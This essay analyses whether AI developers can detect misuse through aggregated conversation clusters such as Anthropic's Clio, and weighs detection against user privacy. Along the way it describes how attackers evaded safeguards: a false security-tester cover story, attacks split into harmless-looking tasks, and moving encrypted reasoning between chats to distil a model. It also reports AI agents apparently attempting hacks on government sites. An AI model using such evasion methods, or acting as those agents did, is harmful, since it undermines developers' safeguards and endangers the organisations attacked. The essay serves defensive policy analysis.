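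Distillation shows why the authorities shouldn't exempt everything that companies label as security. A company that trains on Claude's answers may be creating a dangerous model without safeguards, but it also competes with the firms that want to block it. The Forum's narrow categories and list of permitted uses are a sensible answer. So is the 2015 law's exemption, though it covers cyber threats and would probably not cover a prompt that extracts advice on biological weapons. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance, which would help honest companies without exempting them from the law.

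Liability is a stronger reason not to share, as it is with reports to authorities. The US government used to run a council in which infrastructure companies could discuss attacks with some legal protection. Its replacement lacks that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The Frontier Model Forum says that companies will share less if taking part in a voluntary exchange triggers a duty to report to a regulator.

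The Forum's members would benefit from such a shield, but a badly drafted one would let a company conceal a scandal by including it in a shared report. Aviation has a good compromise that protects the report but not the facts in it. Under a similar AI law, a patient's lawyer could not use the hospital's warning to other hospitals, but could still demand the chat, the medical records and the nurse's testimony.

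Concern for reputation may be the biggest obstacle to sharing, because no law can stop customers from judging developers by what they report. A developer that reports 50 near misses looks more dangerous than one that reports none, although it may only be looking harder. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing written accounts with broad categories that each cover many reports. This would protect both patients and companies, but it would give developers too little information to fix a model, as do the alerts that OpenAI receives from customer-held records. An intermediary could keep the details and release them only to the developer whose model was involved, while everyone else saw only the category.

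## Whether aggregated insight is enough to reveal new misuse

Companies can only warn one another about misuse that somebody has noticed. A developer that wants to notice it while reading as little as possible would start with aggregated usage insights, which describe many conversations together and no single one. Five premises have to hold if it is to need nothing else:

1. The misuse passes through traffic that the developer can process.
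2. There is enough of it to survive aggregation.
3. The summary keeps the feature that makes it misuse.
4. Someone recognises it in time.
5. The developer can act without identifying anyone.

If each of the five premises were true in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all five would be true in only about a third. In practice the premises aren't independent, because a large and clumsy campaign is likely to satisfy several at once.

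### What Clio found

The best evidence for the argument comes from Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising and grouping conversations. Tamkin and colleagues describe how an analyst might open the broad "Writing" category on Clio's map, notice a large cluster called "Formulaic content generation for SEO" (search engine optimisation), and flag it as a possible breach of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic found a spam network in late September 2024 because many automated accounts used similarly structured prompts. It has also used Clio to find people who tried to resell access to Claude without permission.

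Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues compared the classifiers' and Clio's ratings of how concerning each cluster was. The correlation was 0.71, so either rating explains about half of the variation in the other. Besides the false alarms about CVs and the missed translations, the classifiers had occasionally mistaken programming questions about security, networking or web scraping for hacking. This comparison can't reveal a harm that both systems missed.

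Anthropic also uses Clio when it doesn't know what to look for. It did so when it launched computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, and in the months before the 2024 US election. In their announcement, Tamkin and colleagues don't name any particular danger they discovered on either occasion. Perhaps there was none, or Anthropic preferred not to publish it. Either way, these two examples are much weaker evidence than the spam network.

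Even the spam network satisfies only four of the premises. The accounts were in Claude's consumer app, there were many of them, their requests still looked alike after being summarised, and Anthropic noticed them while they were still active. But to ban the accounts, Anthropic had to find out which ones were behind the cluster.

### Misuse the developer never receives

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September by people who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. An attacker who runs an open model on their own computer sends no data to the developer, so no method of analysing traffic can reveal the misuse.

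Resold access is a more complicated problem. Resellers often depend on API keys stolen from legitimate customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic still processes the text sent with a stolen key, but the requests appear to come from the customer. In another case, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to what it claimed was Claude but secretly passed buyers' requests to a different model, so Anthropic would have had no text to summarise.

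Developers also exclude some of the traffic they process from aggregated analysis. For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio on its consumer app and part of its own API traffic, but excludes some accounts, including trusted organisations with zero data retention.

Attackers may also use several companies' models for one job. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions an influence operation, probably Russian, that had ChatGPT write video prompts apparently meant for other models. OpenAI could see the prompts but not how they were used. US security agencies have recommended that providers share intelligence about attempts to copy their models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Sharing intelligence would help when no one company can see all of the activity.

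A defender of the argument could reply that seeing a small part of an operation is sometimes enough to expose it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against dissidents that involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake social media accounts and local Chinese AI models. OpenAI had evidence of only one ChatGPT account used by the agency responsible, as CyberScoop reported, but that account was enough to expose the campaign. This is a good reason to monitor the leading models even though attackers have alternatives, but not to rely on aggregates, because one account would not have produced a cluster that analysts were allowed to see.

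The British centre also said that the attacks were not new in kind, only faster, cheaper and more persistent. Anthropic similarly concluded that none of the cyberattacks in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique. If that is generally true, developers need tools for discovering unknown misuse less than the argument assumes, at least for cyberattacks, because a classifier can look for known techniques.

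### Small numbers and serious harm

Suppose a developer shows its analysts only clusters of at least 1,000 conversations. A campaign of 200 conversations disappears, even if the program puts all of them in the same cluster. A campaign of 5,000 can appear. But if the developer analyses only one conversation in ten, about 500 of those 5,000 will be in the sample, so that campaign disappears too. It would need roughly 10,000 conversations to reach the minimum. (The figures are invented, and a noisy threshold under differential privacy would hide small campaigns in a similar way.)

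The number of conversations is a poor guide to how much harm they do. Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a group, which the company believes the Chinese state sponsored, that used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The cases that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026 vary even more in size:

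| Case | Who was behind it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | One criminal | Stole data from at least 17 organisations |
| Espionage, 2025 | One group | Attacked about 30 organisations and broke into a few |
| Hacktivism, 2026 | One person | Got inside at least 14 organisations |
| Fake news sites, 2026 | One account | Published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites |
| Copying of OpenAI's models, 2026 | About 15,000 users | Extracted reasoning that OpenAI keeps hidden |

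The hacktivist is probably the clearest example of serious harm from very little traffic. This French-speaking person attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one campaign platform. They then used tens of millions of rows of stolen data to build a website where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. Anthropic writes that one person created the entire website.

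The fake news sites show that aggregation may hide even a large volume of text. A cluster of one account's articles would fall short of Clio's minimum number of separate accounts, whether it held 80 articles or 8,000. That rule would protect a patient who writes about her illness every day, but it would also have hidden this operation. The operation seems to have done little harm, since Anthropic found that most of the articles attracted hardly any readers, but a more skilful operator could have reached more people.

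Known attackers are also rare. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week among millions of users. The true number of attackers is presumably higher, because this count excludes any that Anthropic missed.

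Some abuse, however, is spread across so many accounts that it can be seen only by looking at them together. In the campaign to copy OpenAI's models, the attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model in another to decrypt it and write it out. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four each, which would hardly make any one account stand out. By 28 July there were 15,000 suspicious users. According to eSecurity Planet, a larger effort against Anthropic involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Anthropic attributed it to three Chinese companies. China's government rejects the American accusations.

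A developer could also lower the minimum or drop it, as Anthropic does in Clio's safety version. A campaign of 200 conversations might then appear, but so might a group of 200 innocent people or one person with an unusual problem. As the groups an analyst can see get smaller, the results become more like reports on individuals.

Small or scattered activity is harder to see in aggregates that leave out groups below a minimum size. Lowering that minimum to find such activity weakens the privacy protection that made aggregates attractive.

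### What the summary leaves out

Misuse often looks like ordinary work. OpenAI has written about "gray zone" requests, such as translating a text or editing code, which are harmful only in certain contexts. A summary can describe such a request accurately without any sign of misuse.

In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian influence operation in Latin America that ran a self-styled research centre. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and OpenAI mostly did not see them use it to create campaign content. Clio might summarise such a chat as "draft a progress report for a manager" and group it with similar chats from thousands of ordinary users.

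Clio's privacy rules can also remove evidence of misuse. Anthropic closed an account used by a Russian speaker in Bangui, Central African Republic, to produce daily material for a local radio station. The user instructed Claude to insert pro-Russian and anti-French talking points and to make the stories read as if a person had written them. Without the names of places and organisations, Clio's summary might be "write political news scripts for a radio station", which would also describe the work of many legitimate journalists.

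Members of the espionage group falsely told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity company testing its clients' defences, and they divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. A model that summarises a conversation sees only that conversation, so it may well repeat the cover story.

The developer could look for signs of misuse other than topic. Clio can group conversations by other attributes, and an analyst can colour the clusters on its map by growth rate, classifier scores or how often Claude refused to help. A cluster of routine office tasks would be worth investigating if it tripled in a week or if Claude refused far more often than usual. An analyst could also check whether prompts seemed to come from a template. This might have exposed the fake news sites, because their prompts all specified the same output format, exact character limits and three or four internal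 links per article.

Metadata can also provide evidence that is missing from the text of conversations, and so from any summary of what they were about. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that the company traced campaigns to particular AI companies through internet addresses, details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms. Accounts that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods.

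This reply mostly succeeds, but it weakens the claim to privacy. A payment card identifies a person far more reliably than a request for a blog post does, so a developer that compares payment details, devices and internet addresses instead of reading text may learn more about who its users are. Anyone who judges a method only by whether staff read conversations would miss this.

### How developers found out

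Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four ways the company learns of misuse: its own detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. It doesn't give the number of cases from each, but the published cases suggest that outsiders matter a great deal.

- Anthropic began its review of the Bangui account after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner.
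- Anthropic detected "suspicious activity" by the espionage group in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out how far it went. It did not explain what had looked suspicious.
- After discovering the extortion case, Anthropic built a classifier for that kind of activity. The classifier could help with the next such case but was no help in finding this one.
- OpenAI has not explained how it first noticed the campaign to copy its models, and told CyberScoop that it would not say more "for security reasons".

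It is also unclear when OpenAI noticed the campaign. Johnson writes that the company first spotted low-level activity on 1 July, almost four weeks before it stopped the campaign. If so, OpenAI recognized the activity quickly but responded slowly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* refers only to the "earliest observed activity" in the first week of July, which could also mean that investigators found those early prompts in old logs after the campaign had grown. In that case, aggregation revealed the campaign only after thousands of people had joined.

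Investigators often need evidence from outside the chats to understand what they have found. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described posts promoting the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as a community of experts in Israel. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of texts published elsewhere. Anyone could have made that check without access to ChatGPT conversations. Another instalment of the report describes a network that kept posting on X after OpenAI had banned its ChatGPT accounts. The Philippine news site Philstar independently discovered part of the network.

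Outsiders have also discovered AI agents misbehaving, possibly without any user having asked them to. For *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of a Portuguese web archive and of a service that scans web addresses. They found two crude, failed hacking attempts by agents, one against a US Department of Education website and one against Canada's national library and archives. They also found aggressive attempts to get data from many other government sites. As far as they could tell, the agents got only public information. The agents had left traces on other people's computers, so the researchers did not need the developers' logs.

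Aggregates might also have revealed these cases. Companies may describe tips more readily than their own methods, since describing a detection tool can help people avoid it. But the spam network is the only case here that a developer has publicly said it discovered through a cluster.

Attackers can also move faster than analysts. Anthropic describes criminals who went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another attacker tried the same approach on roughly 30 AI companies in four days. Analyzing a week of data at a time, as Anthropic did in its early usage reports, would have described most of these break-ins only after they happened.

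Analysts have a better chance of catching slower misuse in time. The hacktivist used stolen keys for a month, and another group used one victim's key for about three weeks. Influence operations take time to find an audience. Anthropic points out that it may see an operation while the people behind it are still planning it and writing the material, whereas a social media company usually sees it only once the posts are circulating. Anthropic removed the account behind the fake news sites before they built a real readership. A weekly review could have been quick enough in all of these cases if the activity had appeared in it.

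### Repairing a flaw and stopping an attacker

A developer can fix faults in its model or safeguards without knowing who exposed them. OpenAI repaired the fault that had let users move encrypted reasoning between conversations, and the repair protects against anyone who might try the same method. Anthropic likewise did not need to look up any players to correct classifiers that mistook Dungeons & Dragons for violence.

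The argument that aggregated insight is enough is much less convincing when a determined person is causing the harm. A developer usually has to suspend that person's account, and the person can open another. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned the accounts used to copy its models, others replaced them within hours, and that one network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once.

OpenAI therefore tries to remove whole networks of accounts. Since the summer of 2026 it has banned thousands of linked accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). Another Chinese outlet, 机器之心, reported in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) that in early November OpenAI also began to limit how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card. Both measures require OpenAI to work out which accounts are linked.

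Banning an account singles someone out, even if the company knows its owner only by an email address and an internet address. A ban under a pseudonym is much less intrusive than a referral to the police, but a mistaken one can still have serious consequences, since users can lose saved prompts, half-finished projects and work for clients along with the account. 机器之心 mentions a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" because of reverse engineering, which means taking software apart to see how it works. OpenAI apologised and restored the account eleven days later. When many other users complained of sudden bans on 8 November, some said they had done nothing unusual. Those complaints are unconfirmed, and OpenAI had not commented when the article appeared.

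The argument that aggregated insight is enough is strongest for widespread abuse that develops slowly and for flaws that a developer can fix for everyone. It is weak for a single capable attacker, and such attackers caused some of the worst harm in the published cases.

### From a cluster to a conversation

The obvious alternative is to scan every conversation for known dangers and have people read whatever the scan flags. Suppose that 10 million conversations include 100 harmful ones. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

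- harmful conversations flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- harmless conversations flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

That makes about 10,100 flags, of which under 1% are correct. At five minutes per conversation, one person would need about 21 working weeks to read them, and nearly all of that time would go to innocent people's chats.

A layered system would use aggregates to narrow the search. Analysts would first look at clusters, and staff could read the text only in clusters they had a specific reason to investigate. Suppose a suspicious cluster contains 10,000 conversations, including 80 of the 100 harmful ones. The same classifier, used only within the cluster, would flag 76 harmful conversations and about 10 harmless ones, so about 88% of the flagged conversations would be harmful.

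That result is too optimistic, because the harmless conversations in a suspicious cluster resemble the harmful ones. In a cluster about breaking into computer networks, for instance, many will come from students and security professionals. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless conversations, there would be 496 false alarms among 572 flags, and only about 13% of the flagged conversations would be harmful.

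| Method | Conversations staff would read | Share that are harmful | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on everything | About 10,100 | Under 1% | 5 |
| Cluster first, same error rate | 86 | 88% | 24 |
| Cluster first, more false alarms | 572 | 13% | 24 |

Even in the less favourable case, staff would read about 9,500 fewer conversations. In exchange, they would miss 24 harmful ones instead of five, including all 20 that were outside the cluster. (All these figures are invented, and the benefit depends on harmful conversations being concentrated in one place.)

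Anthropic already works in roughly this way, since its safety staff can trace a cluster to the accounts behind it. At the time of the 2024 study, it did not use Clio's results to penalise users automatically. In a later threat report, Anthropic wrote that it had detected, investigated and banned accounts by combining Clio with classifiers and hierarchical summarisation, which summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a related division of work, in which some defences protect individual requests and responses while investigators look for coordinated campaigns.

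A layered system can't rely on clusters alone to find misuse. A tip revealed the Bangui account, and a single extortionist's activity might never form a cluster. The developer would still need classifiers for the most serious known dangers and a way to receive warnings from outsiders. Aggregates would mainly help find misuse that nobody had thought to describe, and they would reduce the amount of reading needed to find the rest.

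Analysts also need the original conversations to still exist when they investigate a cluster. If a developer deletes conversations after 30 days and reviews clusters once a month, some of the evidence will be gone before an analyst notices the cluster. More frequent reviews would help. Otherwise the developer has to keep everyone's text for longer so that it can read a few people's, which gives up some of the privacy gained by reading less. The same need to connect events over time led Anthropic and OpenAI to design customer-held monitoring.

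Even if the customer holds the records, someone still has to read them. Anthropic accepts that a person who looks at a flag still adds value "by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives". That seems right, so the layered answer needs a human reader, even if that reader works for the hospital rather than the developer.

### Whether this is still surveillance

The layered approach can still be called surveillance, because an investigation that begins with an anonymous cluster can end with a ban or a police referral for one person. But it can make the surveillance much narrower, which is a considerable benefit.

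The difference would be large for most people. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, someone who has 1,000 harmless conversations in a year has about a 63% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Under a layered system, the patient's request for help moving her scan would probably be in a cluster about medical appointments that no investigator had reason to open.

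The remaining intrusion would fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Anthropic's classifiers have already taken programmers who asked about security to be hackers, and the user OpenAI wrongly banned was a security researcher. Crime novelists and people who translate extremist propaganda for a court might be misjudged in the same way. They could do little to avoid the loss of privacy except use another model.

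Such a system lacks the independent approval that a search warrant requires, although supporters sometimes compare the two because both require a reason before anyone looks. The developer itself writes the rule, decides that a cluster is suspicious and reads the text, whereas a judge who approves a warrant doesn't work for the police. For the comparison to be fair, an investigator would have to write down the reason before opening a conversation, somebody outside the investigating team would have to review a log of every access, and the user would have to learn about the search afterwards unless that would endanger an investigation. The developer would also have to keep the text away from its training and advertising teams. These conditions cover much of the checklist for judging any method of learning about use, but users currently have to trust the company's claim that it meets most of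 them.

Even with a good log, the risk of surveillance depends partly on which clusters staff may investigate. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse a system like Clio for inappropriate monitoring. Anthropic had good reason to look for election-related abuse, but if staff could open the accounts behind any cluster about politics, the same steps would produce a list of people who had asked how to organise a protest. A narrow system would need a rule that staff may open an account only if they already have evidence of a particular prohibited act, such as many accounts posting under false names, and never because of the subject alone.
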